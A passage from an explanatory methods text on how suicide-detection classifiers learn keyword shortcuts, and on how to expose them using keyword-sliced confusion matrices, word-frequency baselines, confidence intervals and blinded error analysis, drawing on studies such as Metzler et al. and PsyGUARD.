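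The clues came from the way crowd workers wrote the sentences. To contradict a description they often added "no" or "nobody", and to contradict a picture of a dog they wrote about a cat. Gururangan and colleagues then split the test set into an easy part, which the simple classifier had labelled correctly, and a hard part, which it had not. The best of three full inference models scored 93% on the easy part and 73% on the hard part. The score on the hard part was still far above chance, so the model had learned more than these clues, but its overall score of 86.5% overstated its ability.

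The problem persists when a language model replaces crowd workers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could also predict many labels from the second sentence alone when large language models had written it. Synthetic posts about suicide are likely to contain similar shortcuts.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) provides the clearest evidence that a model can have the relevant ability and not use it. The paper examines the rule that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. In MNLI, another inference dataset, 2,158 training examples supported this rule and 261 contradicted it. About half of the 261 had a negation in the first sentence only, so a model could label them correctly with another crude rule about negation.

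They then tested BERT on sentences where the rule fails. For pairs such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", its accuracy was 0%. Other research had shown that BERT can do grammatical tasks that require distinguishing subjects from objects. When McCoy and colleagues added training examples in which the rule fails, the same architecture did very well on new sentences of those types. The original training data had too few such examples for BERT to learn to use the distinctions it could already represent.

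In MNLI, about 8 examples supported the word-overlap shortcut for every one that contradicted it, compared with 60 to 1 for "suicide" in the invented dataset. The comparison is rough, because word overlap between two sentences is a different kind of feature from a single word.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take a stricter position. They argue that in a test of language understanding no single word should predict the label, because its contribution depends on context. "Amazing" is more common in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. To find words that break this condition, they compare the share of texts with one label among those containing the word, p̂, with the share expected by chance, p₀:

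z-statistic = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of texts with the word. For "suicide" in the invented dataset, p̂ is 600/610 and the statistic is about 24. If the developer replaces 290 ordinary negatives with hard ones, p̂ falls to 600/900, but the statistic is still 10 because the word now appears in more texts. The test shows whether an association is larger than chance would produce, but is less informative about how harmful the association is.

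Their account of how such associations arise also fits keyword-based collection. If the word is equally common in both classes, but the person assembling the dataset discards each negative text that contains it with probability r, the share of positives among texts with the word becomes 1/(2 − r). A share of 98.4% corresponds to discarding 98.3% of those negatives. Collecting more posts in the same way does not change the share.

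The word is a useful cue for a suicide classifier, so requiring that no word be informative about the label goes too far. Gardner and colleagues themselves accept that using "amazing" is sensible if the only aim is to classify reviews accurately.

### Which features a network learns first

*Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, summarises experiments in which networks first learned differences in the average values of features and only later how features combine. Language models' early predictions likewise follow the frequencies of single words. One would therefore expect a classifier to learn the word "suicide" before the phrase "not considering suicide". But *Position* also warns that networks may favour whatever is frequent in the data, and that simple patterns may just happen to be frequent.

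*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a simplified network at first learns a misleading feature faster if that feature is common and strong enough compared with the intended one. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) reports similar theoretical results for transformers and treats a low loss early in training as a sign that an example contains an easy feature.

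Whether the network later moves on to the harder feature depends on the data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare learning to compressing a dataset. The total cost of a rule is the number of bits needed to describe it, plus the bits needed to correct its predictions on each example. A complicated rule becomes worthwhile once the dataset has more than N examples:

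N = extra bits to describe the complicated rule / bits it saves per example

In the invented dataset, a rule that used context to classify every post containing "suicide" correctly would save an average of 0.037 bits per post, across all 2,000 posts, compared with using the word alone. If the rule took 2,000 extra bits to describe (another invented figure), the total saving would match that after about 54,000 posts. With the 290 hard negatives included, the rule would save 0.41 bits per post and reach that point after about 4,800 posts.

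This qualifies what Gardner and colleagues say about more data. A larger dataset collected in the same way has the same association, but it also has more counterexamples, and eventually there may be enough of them for a network to learn to use context. Adding hard negatives achieves this with much less data. Collecting more data also helps only up to a point, because the network may then learn complicated cues that identify where an example came from, such as the style of a particular forum. Marty and colleagues confirmed the predicted switches on images of handwritten digits, with colour as the shortcut and shape as the intended feature, so the figures for posts are only an illustration.

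A model can learn a shortcut from a word that appears in very few training examples. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) inserted actors' names into film reviews so that one name always came with a positive label and another with a negative label, then fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on the reviews. When the names appeared in just 0.3% of the training reviews, adding the name linked to the opposite label to test reviews lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points on average. At 1%, the model misclassified every such review. Even a name that matched its label only 80% of the time, in 0.1% of the training reviews, lowered accuracy by 4 points. Eshuijs and colleagues traced the effect partly to components in the later layers that move the output towards a label based on the name alone.

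The experiment shows how few examples fine-tuning needs to attach a label to a word. However, the word was an actor's name, which is unrelated to whether a review is favourable, while "suicide" is closely related to suicidal ideation. The experiment therefore doesn't show how heavily a model will rely on a word that is partly relevant.

### Word frequencies against BERT on broadcast transcripts

Metzler, Baginski and colleagues (2024), from the group behind the Twitter study, made a direct comparison on suicide-related text. For *A machine learning approach to detect potentially harmful and protective suicide-related content*, they hand-labelled 2,519 radio and television transcripts from Oregon and Washington. The labels describe the reporting, such as whether an item covers a celebrity's suicide or repeats a myth, not the speaker's state of mind.

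They fine-tuned BERT separately for each label and compared it with a model based on TF-IDF. TF-IDF gives each word a weight that rises with its frequency in a transcript and falls with the number of transcripts that contain it. A linear classifier then adds up the weighted words and word pairs.

Neither model was clearly better overall. Both scored above 0.90 in macro-F1 for celebrity suicides, where learning the names of the celebrities who died that year could be enough to predict the label. Transcripts mainly about assisted suicide, attempted suicide or murder-suicide were also easy to classify despite few training examples, probably because they contain words such as "euthanasia", "attempt" and "homicide".

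BERT's precision was 0.15 to 0.20 higher for three labels: suicidal ideation, myths, and explanations that blame a suicide on a single cause. Metzler and colleagues suggest that context and connotation matter more for these labels. But BERT often missed more of the positive transcripts. Its recall was 0.40 lower for myths, 0.22 lower for single-cause explanations and 0.17 lower for items that mention alternatives to suicide.

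They attribute the low recall mainly to the small number of positive examples, since most of the yes-or-no labels applied to only 6% to 14% of transcripts. Two differences between the models may also have contributed. BERT read only the first 512 tokens, which cut off about 17% of the transcripts, while the word-frequency model read everything. The linear classifier also gave extra weight to rare classes, which tends to raise recall and lower precision, and the paper describes no such weighting for BERT. BERT's higher precision may therefore not come entirely from its use of context.

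BERT had a clear advantage in the earlier Twitter study. The researchers think context may matter more in a short tweet than in a long transcript, where many words point to the same topic.

### What a word-frequency baseline can show

Geirhos and colleagues recommend checking whether a model that lacks the intended ability does surprisingly well. For a suicide classifier, the obvious candidate is a word-frequency model trained and tested on the same posts as the transformer. A word-frequency model takes minutes to train on an ordinary computer. An even simpler baseline flags every post that contains the word "suicide".

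If the transformer scores only slightly higher than the word-frequency model, the benchmark mostly measures how well a model uses vocabulary. A high score is then poor evidence that the transformer can interpret denials or identify who is speaking. On the Robin corpus, for example, counts of words and word pairs were enough for most of the task.

A small gap does not prove that the transformer uses the same words. Two classifiers can each mislabel 100 of 1,000 posts and have no errors in common. One might flag news reports and denials while the other misses long, rambling disclosures. A large gap doesn't rule out keyword shortcuts either, since the transformer's lead may come from a wider vocabulary.

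It helps to compare the two models' errors post by post and to calculate their scores separately on the keyword slice. Developers can also use the easy and hard split from Gururangan and colleagues by testing the transformer on the hard posts, which are the ones the word-frequency model got wrong. Someone should read those posts first, because a wrong label can also make a post count as hard.

The baseline should include a version without word pairs, because a model that counts pairs can learn "not suicidal" as a unit and so handle some negation without capturing the meaning of the whole sentence.

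### Whether pretraining prevents the fault

BERT and its successors may have already learned from large amounts of text how negation, irony and reported speech work. If so, a few labelled examples should be enough to show them which of these matter, and the simplified networks in the theory would be a poor guide to their behaviour.

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) tested models on language inference and paraphrase recognition. They found that pretrained models cope better with misleading correlations than models trained from scratch, because they generalise from a small number of counterexamples. When counterexamples were scarce, pretrained models did as badly as the others.

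More recent results show that a strong association in the data does not always become a shortcut. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used language models to remove suspicious patterns from texts without changing the correct label, then measured how much the classifier's probability changed. Of ten patterns associated with labels in MNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, which had more extensive pretraining, on six. Neither model relied on one of the patterns, even though its odds ratio was 10. On the sentences from McCoy and colleagues, RoBERTa reached 74% accuracy and BERT about 52%, where chance is 50%.

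The advantage did not extend to toxic comments, where both models relied on all ten patterns, most of which involved words for groups such as religions or ethnicities. In the group of comments each model handled worst, RoBERTa was right 56% of the time and BERT 59%. For film reviews and similar texts, Ravuru and Srivastava found no reliance on any of the 13 word patterns they could test, although the words predicted the label well. This result comes from a single training run on each of two datasets.

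The word "suicide" is relevant to the label, as "wonderful" is in a film review, but it also occurs in many harmless texts that a carelessly built dataset leaves out, as the name of a religion does. Its odds ratio alone is not enough to predict which of these two cases a given classifier will resemble.

Pretraining also fails to help if the classifier on top learns a shortcut. In *Truth over Tricks*, a study of misinformation detection, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on BERT's pretrained vectors, which they kept fixed. A language model had rewritten the training texts so that tone or word choice correlated with the label. When they reversed this correlation in the test set, accuracy fell from 78% to below 10%. The accuracy of language models that were only prompted, not trained on these labels, changed little, but it was much lower to begin with.

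None of these experiments tested the detection of suicidal ideation, but an experiment that did would be fairly simple. Researchers could fine-tune the same transformer on training sets that are identical except for the number of negatives containing "suicide", say 0, 10, 100 and 300. They would also train an untrained copy of the network and a word-frequency model on the same sets. Every test post would contain the word. Half would be disclosures, and the rest would be denials, jokes, news and worry about others.

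If pretraining is enough, the pretrained transformer should separate the two halves well with ten counterexamples or none. If it needs hundreds, the dataset matters more than the objection implies. People would have to label each test post, because a denial posted in r/SuicideWatch has a positive forum label, and scoring against that label would count a correct negative prediction as an error.

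## Reading the confusion matrix

A confusion matrix is a table that counts texts by true label and predicted label. A single matrix for the whole test set can hide a keyword shortcut. Developers can reveal the shortcut by making separate matrices for texts with and without the trigger word.

### A keyword rule with 93% accuracy

Suppose a test set has 1,000 posts, of which 200 express suicidal ideation. The word "suicide" occurs in 170 of the positive posts and 40 of the negative ones. A program that flags every post with the word, and no others, produces this matrix:

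| All posts | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Negative | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 210 | 790 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is 93% (930/1,000), precision is 81% (170/210) and recall is 85% (170/200). Even macro-F1 is 0.89. A reader can't tell from these figures that the program relies on only one word.

The keyword slice looks very different:

| Posts with "suicide" | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
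|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 170 | 0 | 170 |
| Negative | 40 | 0 | 40 |

So does the matrix for the remaining posts:

| Posts without "suicide" | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Negative | 0 | 760 | 760 |

Each matrix has an empty column, which indicates a pure shortcut. The program is wrong about every negative post that contains the word and every positive post that lacks it. Accuracy is still 81% in the keyword slice, where most posts are positive, and 96% in the rest, where most are negative. Developers therefore need to check accuracy for each true label separately within each slice.

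A second invented classifier, which uses some context, has exactly the same overall matrix:

| Posts | Number | Flagged by keyword rule | Flagged using context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, with "suicide" | 170 | 170 | 150 |
| Negative, with "suicide" | 40 | 40 | 15 |
| Positive, without it | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Negative, without it | 760 | 0 | 25 |

Both classifiers flag 170 positives and 40 negatives, so every score based on the overall matrix is identical. But the second one doesn't flag 25 of the 40 harmless posts that mention suicide, and it flags 20 of the 30 disclosures that don't mention it.

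Most fine-tuned transformers will fall between these two classifiers. Even the better one wrongly flags 38% of the negatives that contain the word, but only 3% of those that don't. Some gap is normal, because a denial or a bereavement post resembles a disclosure more closely than a post about football does. A large gap is a reason to investigate further, but does not by itself prove that the word causes the errors.

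Posts outside the keyword slice deserve as much attention as those inside it. *SuiChat-CN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations from Chinese Telegram groups about suicide. In 37.6% of the high-risk conversations, the only warning signs from the paper's list were implicit, such as slang, euphemisms and words that sound like the intended word. A developer who tested only posts with explicit terms would not see how a classifier handles these conversations.

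### Row and column percentages

Many papers print percentages instead of counts. Row normalisation divides each cell by the number of texts with that true label. In the invented example, the positive row becomes 85% flagged and 15% missed, and the negative row becomes 5% flagged and 95% cleared. Column normalisation divides by the number of texts with that prediction, so the flagged column becomes 81% positive and 19% negative.

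With true labels in the rows, row percentages give the recall of each class, and column percentages give the precision of each predicted class. Column percentages depend heavily on how common positives are. If only 1% of posts on a platform are positive and the word appears in the same share of each class as before, the keyword rule will flag about 8.5 positives and 49.5 negatives per 1,000 posts. Its recall is still 85%, but its precision drops from 81% to 15%.

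*Reading Between the Signs* presents EARLY-SIB, a model that uses young people's activity on a Dutch help forum to predict whether they will later disclose suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The paper prints a row-normalised matrix. Recall is 71%, and the average recall of the two classes is 73%, so the model correctly clears about 75% of the other users. However, because fewer than 4% of users are positive, precision is only 0.10, and about nine in ten flagged users are false alarms.

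Readers should also check the axes. *Comparative analysis of BERT-based and generative large language models* puts actual labels in rows and predicted labels in columns, as here, but lists the negative label first, so true negatives are in the top left corner. In the matrix from the Twitter study by Metzler and colleagues, correct predictions run from bottom left to top right, so someone who assumes the usual diagonal would read them as errors.

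When labels have an order, the direction of an error also matters. Krishnan and colleagues found that one version of OpenAI's moderation service put 69 of 123 Behavior posts (56%) and 21 of 54 Ideation posts (39%) in the most severe level, Attempt. They describe such errors as safe for triage but say they cause alarm fatigue, in which staff see so many alerts that they stop paying attention to them.

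### A keyword slice from a youth forum

*Reading Between the Signs* tests different models, which detect suicidal ideation or behaviour in single posts. The best, a fine-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA-3-8B, had an F1 of 0.96 on the whole dataset and 0.88 on the difficult negatives, which are the 138 posts with suicide-related tags that annotators judged negative.

The difference looks small, but the second score is easy to misread. The slice contains no positives, so precision for the negative label is always 1. If r is the share of posts that the model clears, then

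F1 = 2r / (1 + r)

If F1 was calculated as it was elsewhere in the paper, a score of 0.88 means that the model classified 79% of the 138 difficult posts correctly (r = 0.79) and wrongly flagged about 30. Its overall precision of 0.92 and recall of 0.91 imply about 45 false alarms among all 1,438 negatives. The difficult posts therefore accounted for about two thirds of the false alarms but only a tenth of the negatives. The false-alarm rate was roughly 21% for these posts and 1% for the other negatives.

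The paper takes the result as confirmation that the model can distinguish different uses of suicide-related language. This is partly right, because a model relying only on keywords would have flagged nearly all 138 posts. But the overall score depends largely on the other 1,300 negatives, which were much easier because the researchers had excluded posts with the suicide-related tags or words such as "dead" and "kill".

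### Twelve categories of tweets found with the same terms

For their Twitter study, Metzler and colleagues searched tweets from 2013 to 2020 for suicide-related terms, then excluded some common unrelated uses, such as the film title *Suicide Squad* and the phrase "political suicide". The whole dataset is therefore a keyword slice in a broad sense. Since every tweet contained a search term, the presence of one could not separate the classes.

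The researchers labelled 3,202 tweets in several rounds. They began with about 550 typical examples, some found by searching for words such as "lifeline" or "recover". They then used preliminary models to find more candidates for the rare categories, and people labelled them. After two coders reached a kappa of 0.75 on about 500 tweets, the researchers examined the disagreements and refined the definitions. Finally, they added the random sample of 996 tweets.

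The scheme has twelve categories. Ten of them combine a type of message with a perspective, which is either only about the problem or includes some way of coping with it. The table gives the number of tweets in each category.

| Type of message | Problem or suffering | Solution or coping |
|---|---|---|
| Personal experience | suicidal ideation and attempts, 284 | coping, 205 |
| News about such experiences | ideation and attempts, 68 | coping, 27 |
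| Experience of bereaved people | negative, 34 | coping, 34 |
| Reports of particular cases | suicide cases, 514 | lives saved, 13 |
| Calls for action | awareness, 314 | prevention, 457 |

The other two categories are "suicide other", with 440 tweets, and "off-topic", with 812. "Suicide other" includes fiction, historical cases and convincing statements that the author is not suicidal. "Off-topic" covers jokes, metaphors, exaggerations, band names and tweets whose seriousness is unclear.

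Metzler and colleagues made two tasks from this scheme. In one, models had to separate off-topic tweets from the others. In the other, they had to assign each tweet to one of six classes: suicidal ideation and attempts, coping, awareness, prevention, suicide cases and "irrelevant". The irrelevant class combined the seven remaining categories and had 1,428 tweets.

A denial such as "I'm not suicidal" counts as "about suicide" in the binary task and "irrelevant" in the six-class task. The binary matrix cannot show whether a model mistakes denials for disclosures, because denials and disclosures have the same label in that task.

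### Suicide or another use of the word

Metzler and colleagues compared BERT with XLNet, another pretrained transformer, and with a word-frequency model that used single words and word pairs. The scores for BERT and XLNet are averages over five training runs. The test set had 478 tweets about suicide and 163 off-topic tweets.

| Model | Recall, about suicide | Recall, off-topic | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
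| Always "about suicide" | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Word frequencies | 85% | 69% | 81% |
| BERT | 94% | 68% | 88% |
| XLNet | 93% | 67% | 87% |

BERT's recalls correspond to roughly this matrix:

| True label | Predicted "about suicide" | Predicted "off-topic" |
|---|---|---|
| About suicide | 449 | 29 |
| Off-topic | 52 | 111 |

A rule that labelled every tweet containing a search term as being about suicide would put all 641 tweets in the left column. BERT correctly labelled about two thirds of the off-topic tweets, so it was not using such a rule.

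But with these settings, BERT and the word-frequency model recognised the same number of off-topic tweets, such as jokes and metaphors. BERT's higher accuracy came from the row for tweets about suicide, where it wrongly dismissed about 29 and the word-frequency model about 72. Like the one in the later transcript study, the word-frequency model gave extra weight to the rarer class, and its precision for off-topic tweets was only 0.60, compared with 0.80 for BERT.

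The row percentages also help to estimate precision on a more typical mix of tweets. Off-topic tweets made up a quarter of the test set but about a third of the random sample. If BERT's recalls stayed the same, its precision for tweets about suicide would fall from 0.90 to about 0.85.

### Only 13% to 16% of off-topic tweets

Metzler and colleagues also compared BERT with two human coders on 750 new tweets. BERT again found 98% of the tweets that each coder labelled as about suicide, but it recognised only 13% of the tweets that one coder called off-topic and 16% of those that the other did. The coders often disagreed about the off-topic label too, but much less than they disagreed with BERT. The second coder called 44% of the first coder's off-topic tweets off-topic. Kappa was 0.44 between the coders, and 0.15 and 0.21 between BERT and each of them.

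Most of the contrast with the 88% accuracy probably comes from how the researchers chose the tweets. For each of the five relevant categories in the six-class task, they selected 150 tweets that BERT had assigned to it, so an off-topic tweet could enter the sample only if that classifier had misclassified it as relevant. The binary task used a separate classifier, but it had learned from the same tweets and probably made many of the same mistakes. The 68% from the ordinary test is the better estimate for off-topic tweets in general.

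The 13% recall is also based on few tweets. BERT's precision and recall imply that the first coder labelled only about 50 of the 750 tweets off-topic, so BERT recognised six or seven of them.

When one BERT model wrongly judged a tweet relevant, another trained on the same data seldom corrected it. A human reader agreed with the tweet's off-topic label far more often than the second model did. This matters to anyone who plans to have a second classifier check the first one's alerts.

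### Six classes and errors in both directions

The six-class task is closer to detecting suicidal ideation. BERT classified 73% of the test tweets correctly, XLNet 74% and the word-frequency model 66%. Labelling every tweet "irrelevant" would have scored 44%. The table gives the results for the five relevant categories.

| Category | Test tweets | Word-frequency F1 | BERT precision | BERT recall | BERT F1 | XLNet F1 |
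|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal ideation and attempts | 57 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Coping | 42 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Awareness | 63 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Prevention | 91 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Suicide cases | 103 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

BERT's F1 of 0.51 for suicidal ideation is an average. The figure of 0.55 that the paper's abstract gives matches BERT's best run.

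Words other than the search terms could help separate the classes. Prevention tweets often contain "lifeline", "hotline" or "prevention", and the researchers had used some of these words to find examples. The word-frequency model did almost as well as BERT on these tweets, but BERT's lead was much larger for personal stories of ideation and coping.

Another comparison suggests that BERT used more than topical words. When Metzler and colleagues removed stop words before training, macro-F1 on the test set fell from 0.72 to 0.64. Removing punctuation alone made almost no difference.

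The six-class confusion matrix covers the 750 tweets from the comparison with human coders and uses the first coder's labels as the truth. According to the paper's error analysis, most misclassifications were predictions of "irrelevant". The model's main fault would then be missing relevant tweets, whereas a keyword shortcut produces false alarms. The paper treats these misses as less serious because the goal was reliable counts of each kind of tweet, but for a helpline, a missed disclosure could be the most serious error.

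The precision and recall in the paper's appendix contradict its error analysis, in which misses were more common than false alarms. For every 100 tweets that the first coder called irrelevant, BERT labeled 29 irrelevant and put 71 in a relevant category. Its precision for "irrelevant" was 0.53, so it must have used that label about 55 times, including about 26 times for tweets that the coder considered relevant. That makes 71 false alarms to about 26 misses, or nearly three to one. With the second coder's labels, the figures are 65 false alarms and 41 misses.

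The sample also misrepresents BERT's errors on ordinary tweets. It contains too many false alarms and too few misses because the researchers selected tweets that BERT had called relevant. In the ordinary test, BERT missed more than half of the 57 tweets about suicidal ideation. Reconstructing the full matrix for that test from the published scores would be risky because the scores are inconsistent. Accuracy should equal the average of the recalls, weighted by class size, but BERT's recalls give about 69% instead of the reported 73%.

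### What the counts leave open

A confusion matrix does not show why a model made an error. In the comparison with human coders, 40 tweets were jokes, exaggerations or otherwise not clearly serious. BERT labelled 13 of them as suicidal ideation and correctly labelled 18 as irrelevant. All 40 contained a search term, so the presence of one cannot by itself explain why BERT labelled them differently. The model may have relied on a particular term such as "suicidal", on first-person wording or on an emotional tone. Testing these explanations requires changing the text and running the model again.

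A matrix also treats the human label as correct. BERT labelled seven tweets as prevention that the first coder had labelled as awareness. Metzler and colleagues reread them and decided that the coder had been wrong about four. Of the 108 tweets that the coder had labelled as ideation, BERT labelled 13 as coping, but only two of these were clear errors. Most of the others were ambiguous, and many described suicidal thoughts in the past.

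An unexpected pattern in the matrix can reveal faulty labels. *The methodology of Constructing the Large-Scale Dataset* (2026) describes a collection of Russian posts labelled for signs of suicide risk. The matrix showed that models often confused irrelevant posts with posts that contained such signs, partly because annotators had broken the rule that a sign must concern the author. For example, "She said she wanted to die quickly" should have been labelled irrelevant. The researchers then re-annotated the irrelevant posts outside the test set. A developer who blamed only the model might have trained it for longer on the same faulty labels.

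Rates based on a few texts are also uncertain. BERT mistook 13 of the 40 non-serious tweets for suicidal ideation, or 32.5%. A common way to calculate a 95% confidence interval for such a share is Wilson's formula:

interval = [p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.325, n is 40 and z is 1.96, so the interval for the error rate on non-serious tweets runs from 20% to 48%. An accuracy of 88% on 641 tweets has a narrower interval, about 85% to 90%. Even a perfect score on a very small subset is weak evidence. If a classifier labels ten out of ten hard negatives correctly, the upper limit for its false-alarm rate is still 28%.

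The interval accounts only for random variation in which tweets enter the sample. It does not correct for the researchers having chosen these tweets by BERT's predictions, or cover differences between training runs. When Metzler and colleagues trained BERT five times with the same settings on the binary task, its recall for off-topic tweets ranged from 0.59 to 0.73, while overall accuracy varied only from 0.86 to 0.89.

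A developer needs roughly 320 hard negatives, meaning negatives that contain the word, to estimate a false-alarm rate of about 30% to within five percentage points. The invented test set at the start has 40 among its 1,000 posts, so a random sample with the same proportion would need about 8,000 posts. It is usually easier to collect extra hard negatives and report their error rate separately from the overall score.

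## Reading the misclassified texts

A confusion matrix shows how many texts a classifier gets wrong. Finding out what those texts have in common requires reading them, a step researchers call error analysis. Careful reading can show which kinds of sentence the classifier gets wrong and which errors come from the labels, but it can't establish what in a text caused the model's prediction.

### A procedure for two readers

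Many published error analyses consist of a few striking examples. A more reliable procedure has five steps.

1. Divide the test set into true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives, then divide each group by whether the text contains the trigger word. Note the size of all eight groups. Draw about 50 texts at random from each, or take them all if there are fewer.
2. Shuffle the sample and hide the original label as well as the model's prediction and score. A reader who knows that a text is a false alarm will tend to look for something that could have misled the model.
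3. Have two people read every text separately. They first label it according to the written guidelines, then choose codes for any features that could make it hard to classify.
4. Calculate kappa for the labels and for each code. Let the readers discuss their disagreements, but keep a record of their original choices.
5. Reveal the original labels and the predictions, and count how often each code occurs in each group.

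The readers should practise on other texts first. For *PsyGUARD*, three psychology students labelled Chinese messages. Their agreement on the first three batches was 0.51 to 0.57 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. After they discussed the difficult cases and revised the definitions, agreement rose to between 0.74 and 0.82 on the next five batches.

### A list of codes

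These codes cover the common reasons a text with a trigger word may not express current suicidal ideation, along with two problems in the data. The examples are invented.

| Code | What the reader looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The author denies suicidal thoughts | "No, I'm not suicidal, just exhausted." |
| Past state | The thoughts belong to a period that has ended | "I was suicidal at 16. I'm 30 now and doing well." |
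| Another person | The text is about someone else's thoughts or death | "My cousin told me she feels suicidal." |
| Quotation or news | The author repeats or reports something | "Police are treating the actor's death as suicide." |
| Figurative use | The word is part of a joke, idiom or exaggeration | "Releasing the album in August was commercial suicide." |
| Prevention | The text offers help or raises awareness | "Our school is holding a suicide awareness week." |
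| General discussion | The author discusses suicide as a subject | "Why do some religions condemn suicide?" |
| Ambiguous text | The readers can't settle on a label | "Mondays make me suicidal." |
| Wrong label | The original label breaks the guidelines | "I want to die and I mean it," labelled negative |

The last code applies if both readers reject the original label, so they can assign it only after that label is revealed. Many texts need several codes. For example, "My brother isn't suicidal any more" combines negation, a past state and another person. Readers can mark every code that applies and choose one as the main code for counting.

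General discussion of suicide is common enough to merit its own code. *All Models are Wrong, But Some are Deadly* (Schoene, Ramachandranpillai and colleagues, 2024) used a dataset of 3,977 tweets, 1,480 of them about suicide. Only 443 of these expressed the writer's own suicidality. Another 309 discussed suicide philosophically or religiously, compared with 291 news reports and stories, 165 humorous uses and 90 expressions of worry about someone else.

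Codes for time need particularly exact rules. In *Developing a Natural Language Processing tool to identify perinatal self-harm*, Ayre, Bittar and colleagues (2021) had three people annotate clinical records from a London mental health service. Pairwise agreement (kappa) was 0.92 on whether a mention of self-harm was negated, but 0.78 on whether it was current or historical. The researchers had to decide, for instance, to count both events from the month before the record and a "chronic history of self-harm" as current.

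Readers also need to know how people write in the setting the texts come from. Ayre and colleagues found that clinicians sometimes wrote "no history of suicide" about patients. Taken literally, the phrase is pointless for a living patient, so the clinicians most likely meant that the patient had never attempted suicide. A reader would code it as negation and past state. The most common recurring error of this kind in Ayre and colleagues' rule-based tool was missing mentions of "suicide" that the annotators had marked. A classifier with a keyword shortcut would make the opposite error and flag the note.

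Missed disclosures need other codes, such as indirect wording, slang and euphemism. Park and colleagues examined five harmful posts that GPT-4 had classified as harmless or unrelated to suicide. They attributed one error to slang and another to a euphemism for a suicide note.

### Counting codes among correct predictions

If a quarter of the false alarms are news reports, a developer needs to compare them with the news reports the classifier handled correctly before concluding that it handles news badly.

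Suppose a test set has 800 negative texts that contain "suicide". The classifier flags 200 of them and clears 600, and two readers code 100 from each group. For a given code, the estimated false-alarm rate is

rate = (F × f) / (F × f + T × t)

Here F and T are the numbers of flagged and cleared texts, and f and t are the shares of each sample with that code.

| Main code | Share of flagged sample | Share of cleared sample | Estimated flagged | Estimated cleared | False-alarm rate |
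|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 30% | 10% | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| Another person | 25% | 15% | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| Quotation or news | 25% | 40% | 50 | 240 | 17% |
| Figurative use | 10% | 25% | 20 | 150 | 12% |
| All other codes | 10% | 10% | 20 | 60 | 25% |

The classifier flags 36% of the texts about another person but only 17% of the news reports. Someone who read only the errors would have missed this difference, because each group accounts for a quarter of the false alarms.

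### PsyGUARD's three kinds of error

PsyGUARD trains its models on 14,800 Chinese texts that average 30 characters. About 11,000 are users' messages from counselling dialogues, including 4,000 from dialogues generated by ChatGPT, and 3,800 are social media posts. Of the 11 labels, five range from passive suicidal ideation to a suicide attempt, two cover self-injury, and two cover aggression by or against the user. The other two are "exploration about suicide" and "irrelevant".

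A fine-tuned RoBERTa-large reached 91.7% accuracy but a macro-F1 of 0.698. Accuracy is high partly because about 73% of the texts are labelled irrelevant. The dataset has 22 examples of preparing for suicide, so the test set, a tenth of the data, has about two. Missing both instead of finding both would lower accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points and macro-F1 by 0.09. Some of the gap between the two scores therefore comes from very rare labels, and that part is little evidence of keyword shortcuts.

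The developers described three common kinds of error. The model often gave suicide attempts one of the less severe ideation labels. It was "too sensitive to specific terms" and classified texts that explored the subject of suicide as suicidal ideation. It also labelled some irrelevant messages containing the word "death" as suicidal ideation.

The published examples make the second and third descriptions plausible. The model labelled "Suicide is just an extreme way of protecting yourself" as active ideation. It labelled the single word "Death!" as passive ideation, and did the same with a message in which a user denied wanting to die and refused a risk assessment. Two other texts about suicide mentioned a method, and the model labelled both as suicide plans. Different terms may therefore have led the model to different labels.

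However, some of these predictions are easy to defend. The annotators considered "Every time I see my mom, I want to die" irrelevant, but it could fit their guidelines' definition of passive ideation, which is a desire for death without active steps towards it. The guidelines also class the question "Is death a release?" as exploration and the statement "Death is a release" as active ideation. The sentence about protecting yourself is a similar statement, so the model's label is at least consistent with that rule. Blinded readers might well have coded both texts as ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

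Another labelling rule could also produce apparent false alarms. PsyGUARD classifies threats such as "If you leave me, I'll kill myself" as aggression against others, on the grounds that the speaker doesn't really want to die. A model that labels such a message as suicidal ideation would be marked wrong, although a counselling service would probably want to see the message.

RoBERTa misclassified about 120 texts in an average test run. The paper prints 13 examples and does not count each kind of error, so readers cannot tell how much of the problem comes from sensitivity to particular terms. The developers also tested their system on 1,000 messages from a counselling app and reported 95.2% accuracy in detecting suicidal ideation. This figure is hard to interpret without the number of messages that expressed ideation. If only 5% did, a system that flagged nothing would be 95% accurate.

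### False alarms with signs of suicidality

Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues (2023), in *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk among text-based crisis counseling*, show how much a label can affect the number of false alarms. They used 5,992 conversations from SafeUT, a text-based crisis service in the western United States. After each conversation, the counsellor rated the client's suicide risk as low, moderate or high, or made an emergency referral. The researchers merged moderate risk, high risk and emergency referral into "higher risk", which covered 14.7% of conversations.

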